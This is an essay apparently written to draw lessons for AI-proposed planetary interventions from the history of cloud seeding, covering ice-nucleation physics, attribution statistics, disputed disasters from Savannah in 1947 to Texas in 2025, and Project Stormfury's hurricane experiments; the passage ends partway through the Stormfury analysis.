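# What the history of weather modification teaches about planetary-scale interventions proposed by AI

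## How weather modification works and why its effects are hard to see

Weather modification is deliberate action to change rain, snow, hail, fog or storms over hours to days. Its most common form is cloud seeding, in which an aircraft, a rocket or a burner on the ground releases particles such as silver iodide, dry ice or salt into a cloud to change how drops and ice form. People have seeded clouds since 1946, and for most of that time they have argued over whether it works, whom it harms and who has the right to allow it. Those arguments bear on the newer question of what should happen when an AI agent, a system that plans and acts over many steps with tools and limited supervision, proposes to change the weather or the climate.

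Cloud seeding is the closest precedent for planetary-scale interventions. For eighty years, governments and companies have deliberately intervened in the open atmosphere with incomplete knowledge and without the consent of everyone below. The broad definition of weather modification in a letter to the US Congress from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, GAO (2026), covers both cloud seeding and solar geoengineering, a large-scale intervention that means reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth to cool it. The comparison is limited because a seeded cloud is gone within hours, while particles in the stratosphere spread around the world and can stay up for a year or more.

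### From silver iodide to snow

Water can stay liquid below 0 °C because ice is an ordered lattice, and its first molecules must come together by chance in a cluster large enough to grow instead of falling apart. At −40 °C, a cluster of about 250 molecules is large enough, according to LibreTexts' online textbook chapter *Nucleation of Ice Crystals*. At warmer temperatures the cluster must be much larger, so it rarely forms. Clouds can therefore hold supercooled water, which is liquid water below 0 °C, and pure droplets stay liquid down to about −38 °C. Many droplets freeze at warmer temperatures because some particles in the air provide a surface on which the lattice can start, but such particles are often scarce.

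Silver iodide supplies the missing surface on which ice can form. Its crystal structure repeats at a spacing within 2% of that of ice, and it can trigger freezing at −4 °C. The atomic details stayed unclear until Hütner, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Surface reconstructions govern ice nucleation on silver iodide*, split crystals in a vacuum and imaged the fresh surfaces with an atomic force microscope. One face of the crystal ends in silver atoms and the opposite face in iodine. On the silver face, every fourth silver atom is missing, but the rest keep a six-sided pattern. Water vapor formed a continuous sheet of ice there. The iodine face settles into a rectangular pattern, and water gathered on it only in separate clumps.

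They worked at about −170 °C, far from the conditions in a cloud. Miller, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Quantified ice-nucleating ability of AgI-containing seeding particles in natural clouds*, released seeding particles from a drone into real clouds and measured the ice crystals downwind with instruments on a tethered balloon. At −5 to −8 °C, only about 0.1 to 1% of the particles had produced ice. As an explanation, they propose that the particles first take up water and become droplets of solution, which then freeze. When the work won a prize from the journal Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics (*The 2025 ACP Paul Crutzen Publication Award*, 2026), the lead author, Anna Miller, said that nobody had measured the effect in natural clouds before. Operators had by then used silver iodide for decades.

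Once a crystal exists, it grows by taking water from the droplets around it. Molecules escape more readily from liquid water than from ice, so the air next to a supercooled droplet holds more vapor than the air next to a crystal can keep, about 16% more at −15 °C. As vapor settles on the crystal, the air dries a little, and the droplets evaporate and supply more vapor. The Swedish meteorologist Tor Bergeron presented this mechanism in 1933, and it accounts for most winter snow, according to the US National Research Council's review *Critical Issues in Weather Modification Research* (2003). Crystals that grow heavy enough fall. On the way down they may stick together as snowflakes, or collect droplets that freeze on contact and form soft pellets. If the air near the ground is warm enough, they melt and arrive as rain. Clouds too warm for ice produce rain when droplets collide and merge, and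 operators seed those clouds with salts that attract water.

Freezing also releases heat, about 334 joules for each gram of water. A cubic meter of cloudy air several kilometers up might weigh 0.7 kilograms and contain one gram of supercooled water. Freezing all that water warms the air by roughly half a degree Celsius. A cloud rises only while it is slightly warmer than its surroundings, so the extra warmth can carry it higher and draw in more moist air from below.

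Seeders have tried to use both effects. In static seeding, they add a modest number of crystals to a cloud whose supercooled water would otherwise go unused. In dynamic seeding, they use much more silver iodide, enough to freeze the water quickly and make the whole cloud grow. The dynamic theory depends on a long chain of events between the freezing and the rain, and the National Research Council found that experimenters had measured few of those events.

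### The discovery at General Electric

Vincent Schaefer discovered the effect in July 1946 at the General Electric laboratory in Schenectady, New York, during research on aircraft icing. He made small supercooled clouds in a freezer at about −15 °C and tried to turn them to ice. *The Production of Ice Crystals in a Cloud of Supercooled Water Droplets* (Schaefer, 1946) lists carbon, sulfur, talc, volcanic dust and many other powders that had no effect. When he put in a piece of dry ice (frozen carbon dioxide), the whole cloud became ice crystals in less than ten seconds. His senior colleague Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate, worked out that the cold alone was responsible. Any object colder than about −39 °C would have the same effect (*Weather or Not*, Time).

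Another colleague, Bernard Vonnegut, wondered whether a foreign substance with the right crystal structure could start the freezing instead. He recalled in *Early Experiments with Silver Iodide* that he looked through a chemistry handbook for crystals that resembled ice. Silver iodide was among the candidates. It did not work at first because the sample contained sodium nitrate, which acts as an antifreeze, but uncontaminated silver iodide worked very well. Particles about 10 nanometers across were large enough to start freezing, so one gram could in principle supply more than 10^17 of them, which made seeding look cheap.

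On November 13, 1946, Schaefer scattered dry ice from a small plane into a cloud over western Massachusetts. Streaks of snow fell from the cloud, according to a local history, the Town of Rotterdam's *The Home of Cloud Seeding*. General Electric announced the result the next day, and Langmuir said that the method could "generate hundreds of millions of tons of snow over a large area", as quoted in Invention & Technology's *Weather On Demand*. But meteorologists already knew that the clouds in these demonstrations held very little water, according to the National Research Council. Even if all of it had reached the ground, the rain or snow would have been insignificant.

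### What would have fallen anyway

The early flights are among the rare cases in which anyone can see seeding work. A flat layer of cloud is uniform over a wide area and changes slowly, so when a strip of ice crystals appears along the plane's path, observers can tell without statistics that seeding caused it. But a rain cloud grows, mixes with nearby clouds and decays during the experiment. To find out how much rain seeding added, researchers need to know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the intervention. No gauge can measure that, because the same cloud can't be observed both seeded and unseeded. Attribution, which means establishing whether and how far an intervention caused an outcome, therefore requires comparing the rain that fell with an estimate of the rain that would have fallen without seeding.

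GAO's *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024) calls the estimate of how much precipitation would have fallen without seeding the "baseline" and shows how much the percentage gain depends on it. An extra 0.2 inches is a 200% gain in a storm that would have brought 0.1 inches and a 20% gain in one that would have brought an inch.

Rainmakers have often worked without any baseline. In 1891 Robert Dyrenforth, a patent attorney with a grant from the US Department of Agriculture, took explosives to Texas to try to make it rain. His team had no rain gauge and arrived at the usual start of the rainy season. It took credit for every shower, near or far, including those that fell before the explosions, according to an essay from the Science History Institute.

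An unseeded cloud is an imperfect substitute for the missing baseline. Karen Howard, who directed the GAO study, said in remarks published by the Arizona Daily Star that researchers need to find two very similar clouds and seed only one. But no two clouds are identical, and they are not independent. The National Research Council cites experiments in which tracer material released beneath one cloud turned up in rain from neighboring clouds, so a nearby comparison cloud may receive some of the treatment.

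Operators also make the effects of seeding hard to see, because they choose clouds with plenty of supercooled water. If those clouds would naturally yield 20% more rain than the rest, seeding that does nothing will appear to increase rain by 20%. A randomized trial removes this bias because the crew judges a cloud or storm suitable before it is randomly assigned to be seeded or left alone. Early commercial programs couldn't randomize because, according to the National Research Council, sponsors were confident of the result and required operators to seed every opportunity. More recently, one researcher told GAO that some operators may report only positive results to justify their programs to the people paying for them.

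### How many seasons it takes

Chance removes the bias in the choice of clouds but leaves natural variability, the range of outcomes that weather produces with no intervention. Suppose that seasonal rainfall in some district has a standard deviation of 30% of its average, and that seeding adds 10%, which is the middle of the 0 to 20% range of estimates that GAO found in the literature. Someone compares the average of *n* seeded seasons with the average of *n* unseeded ones. They want an 80% chance of detecting the effect (the power of the test) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. The number of seasons of each kind is

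n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of rainfall and δ is the effect of seeding. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. With σ = 30 and δ = 10, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 9, or about 140 seasons with seeding and another 140 without. At one season a year, each set would take about 140 years. Because the ratio is squared, halving the effect to 5% would quadruple the number of seasons required.

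Short programs are misleading as well as inconclusive. With ten seasons of each kind, the chance of detecting the 10% gain is about one in nine. The two averages would have to differ by about 26% to be statistically significant, so any significant gain would overstate the true effect more than twofold. Some early experimenters saw the problem. Leopold and Mordy (1951), in *1948-1949 Trials of the Schaefer-Langmuir Cloud-Seeding Technique in Hawaii*, judged their fifteen tests too few to be conclusive.

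Better designs shorten the time needed to detect an effect. Researchers can randomize individual storms, which come many times a season, although single storms vary more than seasonal totals do. They can also use a nearby unseeded area as a control. If rainfall there has a correlation of 0.9 with rainfall in the target area, it accounts for 81% of the variance in the target, and the experiment needs about 27 seasons of each kind instead of about 140. This works only if the seeding doesn't affect the control area. One person GAO interviewed said such areas are getting harder to find as seeding operations expand.

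### Small differences that grow

A good enough forecast would make all of this unnecessary, because researchers could compute what the weather would have been without seeding and subtract it from what they observed. At the end of 1945, the mathematician John von Neumann called leading scientists to Princeton to discuss deliberately changing the weather. The American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes* describes the main obstacle as predicting how the atmosphere would respond. Computer models offered the only hope of doing that without trying things out.

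In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a limit to that hope. He wanted to repeat part of a computer simulation of weather and typed in numbers from an earlier printout, which showed three decimal places where the machine had kept six. The new run followed the old one for a while, then drifted away until the two bore no resemblance. Two nearly identical states of the atmosphere can develop into quite different weather, a property called sensitivity to initial conditions. The difference between them grows by multiplication. If an error doubles every two days, an error of one part in a thousand becomes as large as the weather itself in about twenty days, and measuring the starting state ten times more accurately delays that by less than a week.

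Weather is predictable for less time at small scales than at large ones, so a forecast for a single cloud fails long before a forecast for a continent. Even an excellent model can therefore give only probabilities for what a seeded cloud would have done untreated. The National Research Council committee thought that anyone who wants to alter severe weather may first have to prove that they can predict what it would do if left alone.

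Some people also hope to use this sensitivity to control the weather. If tiny differences grow into different weather, then a small perturbation, or change to the atmosphere, might divert a storm if made in the right place. Since 2025 researchers have used AI weather models, neural networks trained on past weather, to search for such perturbations. But every unmeasured gust grows in the same way as a deliberate perturbation, so planners cannot predict what weather a perturbation will lead to far enough ahead. Afterwards, nobody can repeat the same month without the perturbation to see what it changed.

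### Four questions that disputes run together

People who argue about weather modification tend to treat several questions as one, but it helps to ask separately whether an intervention works, what else it does, who can prove its effects and who may permit it. For example, cloud seeding might reliably add rain in one valley and take it from the next. It might also cause a flood that no court could trace to it.

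Silver iodide certainly freezes supercooled water, but scientists have long disputed how much extra rain or snow seeding brings to the ground. There is less evidence about seeding's other effects. Some studies found slightly more precipitation outside the target area and others slightly less, and GAO notes that results there are even more uncertain because those places have fewer instruments.

If a flood follows a seeding flight, the victims and the operator may both be unable to prove whether the seeding caused the damage, so it matters who has the burden of proof. The operator usually holds the flight records and has an interest in how they are interpreted.

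Permission for cloud seeding has to come from a body entitled to give it on behalf of those affected. In the United States that body is usually a state government. GAO identified nine states with active cloud seeding programs in 2024. Most require a license or permit, and several set rules for suspending operations when there is a risk of flooding. Tennessee banned cloud seeding that year. Clouds cross state lines, but a permit from one state gives no say to people downwind in another.

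## Disasters blamed on cloud seeding, from Savannah in 1947 to Texas in 2025

The first disaster blamed on modern cloud seeding came eleven months after Schaefer's flight over Massachusetts. By then General Electric had moved its experiments into Project Cirrus, a joint program with the Army Signal Corps and the Navy that used Air Force planes. The company wanted the military to take over partly because it feared lawsuits over side effects, according to *The pathological history of weather and climate modification* (Fleming 2006).

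### The hurricane that turned toward Savannah

On October 12, 1947, a hurricane crossed Florida, flooded the south of the state and headed northeast out to sea. It seemed ideal for a seeding experiment because it was moving away from populated areas. The next afternoon, two B-17 bombers and a B-29 reached it 415 miles east of Jacksonville, according to *70th Anniversary of the first hurricane seeding experiment*, an account by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. The planes lacked good homing gear, so the crews stayed out of the eye and the heavy rainbands and worked on the outer clouds. The lead bomber scattered 80 pounds of crushed dry ice along a run of about 100 miles, and the cloud deck began to break up. It then dropped two 50-pound loads into the top of one large cloud, which kept growing.

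When the scientists flew out the following day, they found the center nearly 100 miles west of where they expected it. The hurricane had swung left by 135 degrees, was moving due west and was getting stronger. It struck Savannah, Georgia, on October 15, killed one person and caused $2 million in damage in Georgia and South Carolina. NOAA puts the landfall in the afternoon, but *Best Track Committee Re-Analysis Comments for 1947* (Hagen and Landsea, 2013), which re-examined the observations for the official hurricane record, puts it at about 6 a.m., with winds of 90 knots (104 miles per hour).

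Langmuir said he was "99% sure" the seeding had changed the storm's course. He was admitting harm but also boasting, because anyone who could steer a hurricane into Savannah might learn to steer one away. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Climate Control*, he wrote in Fortune in 1948 that people would probably be able to abolish most hurricane damage within a year or two.

Francis Reichelderfer, the chief of the Weather Bureau, disagreed with him. He had three meteorologists look for a hurricane that had followed a similar track without seeding, and they found one from 1906. After the bureau published the case, the threats of lawsuits died away. The 1906 storm showed that a hurricane can make such a turn naturally, but not whether the 1947 hurricane would have done so without seeding.

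Even a very rare turn would not have justified Langmuir's confidence. Suppose that one unseeded hurricane in a hundred turns back this sharply. Suppose also that a meteorologist, before the flight, gave one chance in a thousand that dry ice could turn a hurricane, and that if it could, the turn was certain to follow. Once the storm has turned, the probability that seeding was responsible is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

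The turn makes the idea about ninety times more likely, but still improbable. To be 99% sure on the same evidence, Langmuir would have had to start at roughly even odds.

At a symposium in 1951, a young meteorologist named Charles Hosler told Langmuir that forecasters had predicted the hurricane's turn from the steering currents, the large-scale winds that carry a hurricane along. If they had, the turn was no evidence that seeding had changed the storm's path. Hosler added that the storm's natural ice would have overwhelmed the small amount that the dry ice produced. Langmuir answered, in effect, that Hosler was too stupid to deserve an explanation. Fleming's source for this story is Hosler, who told it more than fifty years later, and the claim that forecasters predicted the turn doesn't fit well with the surprise of the crews who went looking for the storm in the wrong place.

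Better evidence came in 1957, when Conrad Mook, Eugene Hoover and Robert Hoover reconstructed the storm's movement from the surrounding weather, dozens of ship reports and reports from Navy reconnaissance flights unrelated to the experiment. They concluded that the hurricane would probably have turned toward Savannah anyway, according to *The Unrealized History of the Military's Utilization of Weather as a Weapon* (Reade, 2015, self-published). There is also evidence that the hurricane had begun to turn before the seeding started. A natural turn is therefore a much more likely explanation than seeding, but the evidence took ten years to assemble, and most of the data came from people outside the project. The seeding planes had carried no instruments that could record changes in the clouds.

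The Air Force made matters worse by denying that its planes had taken part. Most of the press believed the denial and blamed the Navy, and the Air Force quietly admitted its role only in 1953, according to Reade. Years later, Time's *The Storm Killers* still attributed the seeding to the Navy.

Project Cirrus never seeded another hurricane. The uproar delayed further experiments by more than a decade, according to the National Research Council's *Climate Intervention* (2015). In August 1958 government researchers flew four missions to Hurricane Daisy off Florida but released silver iodide on only one. They called off another when the forecast track came too close to land. Project Stormfury, the larger program that followed in 1962, kept its seeding far from shore for the same reason.

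### New York claims the rain, then disowns it

New York City hired a private rainmaker, Wallace Howell, to fill its reservoirs during a water shortage and at first said he had succeeded. By 1951 communities and residents in the Catskill Mountains had filed 169 claims, for more than $2 million, over floods and other damage. City officials then reversed themselves and commissioned a survey to show that the seeding had been ineffective. The claimants won no damages but obtained a permanent injunction against the city, according to Fleming.

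San Diego had faced the same choice in 1916. It had a vague agreement with Charles Hatfield, who evaporated a secret fluid from towers to bring rain. More than 28 inches fell that January, a dam burst, and the flood killed dozens of people. If Hatfield had made the rain, the city owed him $10,000 and might owe the victims far more. The city denied any connection with him and never paid. Hatfield's fluid almost certainly did nothing, and Howell's silver iodide may have done little. Still, people who had heard New York take credit for the rain had good reason to distrust a survey the city ordered after the claims arrived.

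### Rapid City, June 9, 1972

On the evening of June 9, 1972, a flash flood swept down Rapid Creek into Rapid City, South Dakota, and killed 238 people. That afternoon, the Institute of Atmospheric Sciences at the local School of Mines had flown two seeding missions along the eastern edge of the Black Hills. The flights were part of Project Cloud Catcher, a randomized trial sponsored by the federal Bureau of Reclamation. The seeders released powdered salt, which takes up water and can form large drops that start the rain sooner.

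The most detailed account of what followed is by Dennis, in *The Aftermath of the 1972 Rapid City Flood*. Arnett Dennis was on the institute's staff and later helped to prepare the legal defense, so he had a stake in the answer. He is nevertheless frank about facts that hurt his side. The trial had left precise records:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:05–3:43 p.m. | First flight seeds a storm northwest of Rapid City |
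| 4:39 p.m. | Second flight starts releasing about 20 kg of salt just after takeoff |
| 4:58–5:37 p.m. | Second flight seeds a storm over the plains to the southeast |
| About 6 p.m. | Heavy rain sets in at Pactola Dam, upstream of the city |
| After 7 p.m. | Rain begins 8 km west of the city |

The best evidence against the accusation is a set of hourly rainfall maps from the National Weather Service, which had not done the seeding. The agency drew them after the flood from a survey of how much rain had collected in buckets and other containers. Nearly all the water that flooded Rapid Creek fell on 130 square kilometers between Pactola Dam and a small dam at the edge of the city. The maps show that most of this area had received only light rain before 6 p.m., by which time both seeding flights had ended. The exception was a small patch just north of Pactola Dam, which had received more than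 50 millimeters.

Still, the second seeded storm moved northwest at 25 meters per second, and its edge entered the creek's basin about half an hour after the last salt release. Some of the salt released just after takeoff may also have drifted across the northern part of the basin.

#### Who investigated

Four days after the flood, the institute's director, Richard Schleusener, wrote to the mayor and the governor that his group had never seeded the storm that caused it. The Bureau of Reclamation, which had paid for the flights, sent its own team and also cleared the flights. Irving Krick, who ran a commercial seeding company, wrote that the seeding had "quite possibly triggered the chain of events" that led to the disaster.

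Dennis recognized that the director's memorandum could look self-serving. The governor wanted an impartial report, but the official who chose the board of inquiry headed the state's Division of Weather Modification. All three members came from that same small field. Pierre St. Amand ran the Navy's weather modification work in California and played a leading part in wartime rainmaking in Southeast Asia, according to Reade. Robert Elliott was a commercial cloud seeder, and Ray Davis was a law professor who specialized in weather modification. After a week's work, St. Amand presented the board's preliminary findings at a weather modification conference in Rapid City, less than three weeks after the flood. The published version concluded that without the flights "the result would have been the same."

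The conclusion was probably right, but one of the arguments for it was poor. The board calculated that 1.4 metric tons of water had condensed on the salt, about a billionth of the rain that fell. Officials quoted this as proof that the seeding was not to blame. Dennis calls it irrelevant, because the salt was meant to start large drops, which would then collect water already in the cloud. He offers a better comparison, between the seeders' salt and the natural salt in the air. About 4 × 10¹³ cubic meters of moist air flowed into the storm system over six hours. Air of that kind carries at least a microgram of natural salt per cubic meter in particles large enough to start raindrops, for a total of at least 40,000 kilograms. At most a few tens of kilograms of the seeders' salt could have drifted into the storm.

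Critics cited the rainfall map for the whole day as evidence. It showed two broad maxima, each above 300 millimeters, one north of Rapid Creek and the other south of it. A television reporter challenged Dennis to prove that the two flights had not caused them, and a science writer named Metzger repeated the point in the Denver Post. For the flights to have caused the maxima, the effects of the first would have had to move southwest at 2 meters per second and those of the second northwest at 5. But the storm cells were moving from the southeast at 10 to 15 meters per second, and the winds were faster still. Most of the rain in both maxima also fell in the evening, after the flights.

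The institute had a good answer to such claims, but its staff were not free to give it while lawsuits were possible. They even deleted from their report on the storm a discussion of how the rain had formed. In a South Dakota poll in late 1972, about 30% of respondents saw some relationship between the seeding and the flood, and 4% thought seeding was the only or main cause.

#### What the numbers could settle

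Cloud Catcher had a formula for the rain to expect from a storm. If *R* is the rainfall in kilotons and *D* is the depth of the cloud in kilometers, then

R^(1/3) = 1.20 + 1.15 D

The first storm was 12.6 kilometers deep, which gives a prediction of about 3,800 kilotons, and radar measured 1,600. The second was 13.9 kilometers deep, which gives about 5,000, and radar measured 5,500. The first storm therefore fell 2,200 kilotons short of its prediction and the second exceeded its prediction by 500. These differences can't be confidently attributed to seeding, because the radar estimate for a single storm could be wrong by 25 to 50%, which is at least 1,400 kilotons for the second storm. These were also the two tallest storms in the data for 1971 and 1972, where a fitted line is least reliable. The comparison could have revealed an enormous effect of seeding, but it could not rule out a modest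 one.

No one could rule out a subtle effect on later clouds either. Dennis concedes that the seeding might have set off an early downdraft in one cloud, which then affected others that later passed over the hills. Because small disturbances grow, a critic can link a seeding flight to almost any later weather and never be refuted. Krick once speculated that seeding an Atlantic hurricane in 1969 had led to floods in Tunisia. Dennis suggests it is more useful to ask whether the flood was already "locked in" before the flights. He hoped that researchers would one day run a detailed weather model repeatedly from that morning's observations, varying them slightly each time. If the storm appeared in run after run, that would be solid evidence that seeding had not caused it.

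#### The lawsuit

The heirs of five victims sued the United States in 1975 for $1,625,000. Federal law allowed suits over negligence by government employees but not by contractors such as the School of Mines, so the heirs argued that Bureau of Reclamation staff had failed to supervise the experiment. The court dismissed their attempt to sue on behalf of all the victims in 1976, and the rest of the case ended in 1982 on grounds of federal immunity. The two sides never formally argued whether the seeding had caused the flood. Two professors of meteorology told Dennis that they had declined to testify that seeding could have caused it.

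Dennis believed that the heirs would have had to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt. That is the standard for criminal trials. In an American civil suit they generally need to show only that their claim is more likely true than not, but even this is hard to do for a single storm. Suppose that under certain conditions 10% of unseeded storms cause a flood, and that seeding raises the figure to 15%. Out of every 15 floods that follow seeding, 10 would have happened anyway. The chance that seeding caused any one of them is a third, so every victim loses, although seeding really did cause a third of the floods. In general, if *p*₀ is the risk of a flood without seeding and *p*₁ the risk with it, and seeding prevents no floods, the probability that seeding was the cause is

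1 − p₀ / p₁

This passes one half only when seeding more than doubles the risk.

At a hearing in June 1976, the judge asked about floods that had struck the northern Black Hills two days earlier with no known seeding. One of the heirs' lawyers replied that the rain of 1972 had been more "concentrated" and so was unlikely to be natural. Six weeks later, a very similar storm stayed over the mountains of Colorado for hours, dropped more than 250 millimeters of rain and caused the deadly Big Thompson flood. Like the hurricane of 1906, it showed that such storms can occur without seeding.

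On the afternoon of the flood, Dennis had raised the possibility of canceling the second flight because forecasters thought heavy rain might fall in the hills that night. He and the operations director decided to go ahead but avoid seeding over the hills, and the seeded storm moved there anyway. Defense lawyers later told Dennis that their case would have been stronger if nobody had mentioned canceling. Such a law gives operators a reason to leave their doubts out of the record, where an investigator would most want to find them.

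The institute never again seeded clouds for the Bureau of Reclamation. The bureau ran its next seeding experiment in Montana rather than Kansas, partly to avoid tornadoes, and chose clouds too small to produce more than sprinkles. Later projects adopted written rules for when to stop, which Cloud Catcher's work plans had lacked.

### Dubai, April 2024

On April 16, 2024, the United Arab Emirates had its heaviest rain since records began in 1949. One station near Al Ain measured about 255 millimeters in less than a day, and water covered the runways of Dubai's airport. At least four people died in the Emirates and about twenty in neighboring Oman.

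People immediately suspected the country's seeding program, in which aircraft burn salt flares beneath promising clouds. Press reports quoted meteorologists at the National Center of Meteorology, which runs the program, as saying that six or seven seeding flights had gone out in the days before the storm. The center then stated that it had seeded nothing during the storm. Both statements could be true, but to many people the second sounded like a retraction. The center had also spent years telling the public how well seeding worked, claiming that it increased rainfall by up to 30%.

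Meteorologists outside the program had strong reasons to reject the accusation. A large, slow low-pressure system had drawn moist air over the whole region, and it brought heavy rain to Oman and Bahrain as well. Floods had already killed schoolchildren in Oman on April 14. The strongest evidence was that forecast models had predicted extreme rain several days ahead. Those models don't include seeding, so their forecasts showed what to expect without it, and they were made before anyone had a reason to bias them. This is close to the test that Dennis had wanted for Rapid City. It can't rule out that the earlier flights added a little rain, but it shows that seeding did not create the storm.

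### The Texas Hill Country, July 2025

Before dawn on July 4, 2025, the Guadalupe River in central Texas rose about 26 feet in 45 minutes. The floods there and on nearby rivers killed more than 130 people, including 27 campers and counselors at a girls' summer camp. Within a day, people online found that a startup named Rainmaker had seeded clouds in Texas that week.

The company's founder, Augustus Doricko, published the details. On the afternoon of July 2, a plane released about 70 grams of silver iodide into two clouds near Runge, more than 100 miles southeast of the worst flooding. Both clouds had dissipated by 4 p.m., some 36 hours before the river rose. Rainmaker's meteorologists then noticed unusually moist air moving in and suspended operations before the National Weather Service issued its flood watch on July 3.

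Much of the public defense stressed how little 70 grams of silver iodide is. This repeats the Rapid City board's mistake, because seeding is supposed to work with tiny amounts. A better argument is that the seeded clouds were gone a day and a half before the flood. Leftover particles might have drifted toward the hills, but they could not have supplied the water. That came from exceptionally moist tropical air, partly the remains of Tropical Storm Barry, which fed storms that stayed over the same valleys for hours. The forecasts are weaker evidence against a causal role than they were in Dubai, because they warned of flooding but not of so much rain in so small an area. The case therefore rests more heavily on the flight records and on what is known about clouds.

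Rainmaker could answer in detail because it had kept those records before anyone accused it, and outsiders could check its account of the clouds against public weather radar. Many people still did not believe the company. It had raised money by promising to bring water to dry places, and critics could quote that promise against it. Michael Flynn, a former national security adviser, publicly demanded answers about the flight. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene announced a federal bill to make weather modification a felony, joining a campaign that had already produced state bans. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, a Republican like Greene, said there was "zero evidence" that weather modification had played any part.

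Some of the distrust was much older than the company. Bunk's *Why It's So Hard to Bust the Weather Control Conspiracy Theory* traces part of it to 1947 and to Langmuir's claim to be "99% sure", which has persisted despite the studies that refuted it. The government later gave people further grounds for suspicion by secretly seeding clouds in wartime and lying to Congress about it.

An independent investigator might have persuaded more people, but no federal agency is responsible for investigating seeding flights after a disaster, as the National Transportation Safety Board is for plane crashes. A 1971 law requires operators to report their own activities to the federal government, and the National Research Council found that this was the only federal control on routine seeding.

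## Project Stormfury, the attempt to weaken hurricanes

In September 1961 the US Weather Bureau and the Navy dropped silver iodide into Hurricane Esther, and its strongest winds fell by about 10%. The experiment led them to set up Project Stormfury the following year, according to NOAA. The project lasted until 1983 and seeded only three more hurricanes. Its scientists rehearsed their flights, published their doubts and took advice from skeptics, yet they came to believe that seeding caused changes that also occur naturally in hurricanes.

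### A new ring of cloud

A hurricane's strongest winds blow in the eyewall, the ring of tall clouds around its calm center. Air spirals in over the warm sea, picks up heat and moisture, and rises in this ring. The air loses some of its angular momentum (its speed around the center multiplied by its distance from the center) to friction with the sea, but it keeps much of it, so it circles faster the closer it gets to the center before rising.

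The Stormfury scientists wanted the air to rise sooner. If they seeded the clouds just outside the eyewall, supercooled water there would freeze and release heat. The warmed clouds would grow taller and draw up moist air that was on its way to the eyewall. The old eyewall would then fade, and a new one would form farther out, where the air circles more slowly. Outside the eyewall, wind speed falls off roughly with the square root of distance from the center. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the radii of the old and new rings, the top winds *v*₁ and *v*₂ are therefore related by

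v₂ / v₁ ≈ (r₁ / r₂)^(1/2)

A ring that moved from 20 to 25 miles out would lower the top wind by about 11%.

The project began with a different theory. In 1961 the meteorologist Robert Simpson had proposed that freezing the water in the eyewall itself would warm the air by 1 or 2 °C and so weaken the pressure differences that drive the wind. Stanley Rosenthal's computer model of a hurricane later indicated that extra heat would weaken the storm if released outside the ring of strongest winds. But freezing could supply only a tenth to a hundredth of the heat needed to weaken the storm in the model. The project's director, Cecil Gentry, and his colleague Harry Hawkins addressed this shortfall in the annual report for 1970, U.S. Naval Weather Service Command and NOAA's *Project STORMFURY* (1971). They proposed that freezing merely triggers the growth of the clouds, and that water vapor condensing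 in them supplies most of the heat.

Gentry and Hawkins developed this theory after the project's most successful experiment, partly to explain it. The model gave the theory limited support, because Rosenthal had put the extra heat into the model himself. It showed what such heat might do to a hurricane but not whether silver iodide could produce that heat.

### The value of slightly weaker winds

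The force of the wind on a building rises with the square of the wind's speed, so a wind 10% slower pushes with 19% less force. *Project Stormfury hypothesis* (Sheets, 1981) estimated that reducing the strongest winds by 10 to 15% would cut damage by 20 to 60%. Hurricanes Betsy in 1965 and Camille in 1969 had each caused more than $1.4 billion in damage. In a rough calculation made before Sheets's, Gentry estimated that if ten more years of research reduced the damage from just one such storm by 10%, the country would get back about ten times what it had spent.

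These estimates left out some possible harms. When Rosenthal simulated seeding, the top wind fell by about 10%, but the total energy of the winds rose by about 20%. The project's advisory panel warned that this could significantly increase the storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane drives ashore. Resources, a magazine on environmental policy, argued that weaker hurricanes might attract people to dangerous coasts, just as dams and other flood controls had encouraged people to build on flood plains. Total flood damage had not fallen despite those controls.

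### Eight days of seeding

Project Stormfury and its forerunner seeded four hurricanes on eight days, and the winds fell by 10 to 30% on four of those days, according to NOAA.

| Date | Hurricane | Seedings | Change in strongest wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 16, 1961 | Esther | 1 | −10% |
| September 17, 1961 | Esther | 1 | None (silver iodide missed the clouds) |
| August 23, 1963 | Beulah | 1 | None (silver iodide missed the clouds) |
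| August 24, 1963 | Beulah | 1 | −14% |
| August 18, 1969 | Debbie | 5 | −31% |
| August 20, 1969 | Debbie | 5 | −15% |
| September 26, 1971 | Ginger | Several, in outer clouds | No response |
| September 28, 1971 | Ginger | Several, in outer clouds | No response |

Hurricane Debbie made the project famous. On August 18, 1969, thirteen planes set out from Puerto Rico for the storm, about 650 nautical miles away. Five Navy jets reached it roughly two hours apart. Each crossed the eye, entered the eyewall on the far side and released 208 canisters, which gave off silver iodide as they fell. Two other planes took turns crossing the storm at 12,000 feet to measure the wind.

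The annual report for 1969, U.S. Naval Weather Service Command and NOAA's *Project Stormfury* (1970), shows that the strongest wind at that height fell from 98 knots (113 miles per hour) before the first seeding to 68 knots (78 miles per hour) five hours after the last. The storm regained its strength on August 19, and the planes seeded it again the next day. This time the strongest wind fell from 99 knots to 84 within six hours of the last seeding.

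On August 20 Debbie had two eyewalls, about 10 and 20 nautical miles from the center, each with its own peak in wind speed. The inner peak began to weaken after the second seeding, but the outer one showed no net decline until after the fifth. Gentry thought this made the response more impressive than the overall decline of 15%. Later research interpreted the two eyewalls differently.

The scientists had a reasonable explanation for two of the days without a response, which was that the silver iodide had fallen into the clear air of Esther's eye and into a nearly cloudless part of Beulah. These misses seemed to support the theory, because the winds had dropped only when the silver iodide reached the clouds.

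Ginger was a broad, weakening storm with no compact eyewall, so the crews seeded clouds far from its center and used about 600 flares on the second day. According to Resources, Gentry said afterwards that the observations revealed changes in the seeded clouds and in the storm's structure. But the project's own account, which Gentry co-wrote, concluded that direct evidence of any significant stimulation of storm clouds was "totally lacking". It suggested that the crews had used too much silver iodide. *Project Stormfury* (Weickmann, 1978), a critique from another NOAA laboratory, rejected that explanation because too much silver iodide would have frozen all the available water and released all its heat, which is what the theory required.

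### How convincing Debbie was

Gentry compared Debbie with 502 periods of similar length in other tropical cyclones. Only 9% of them showed a rise in central pressure as fast as Debbie's on August 18. The fall in Debbie's winds on August 20 was less unusual, but it also came when seeding could have caused it.

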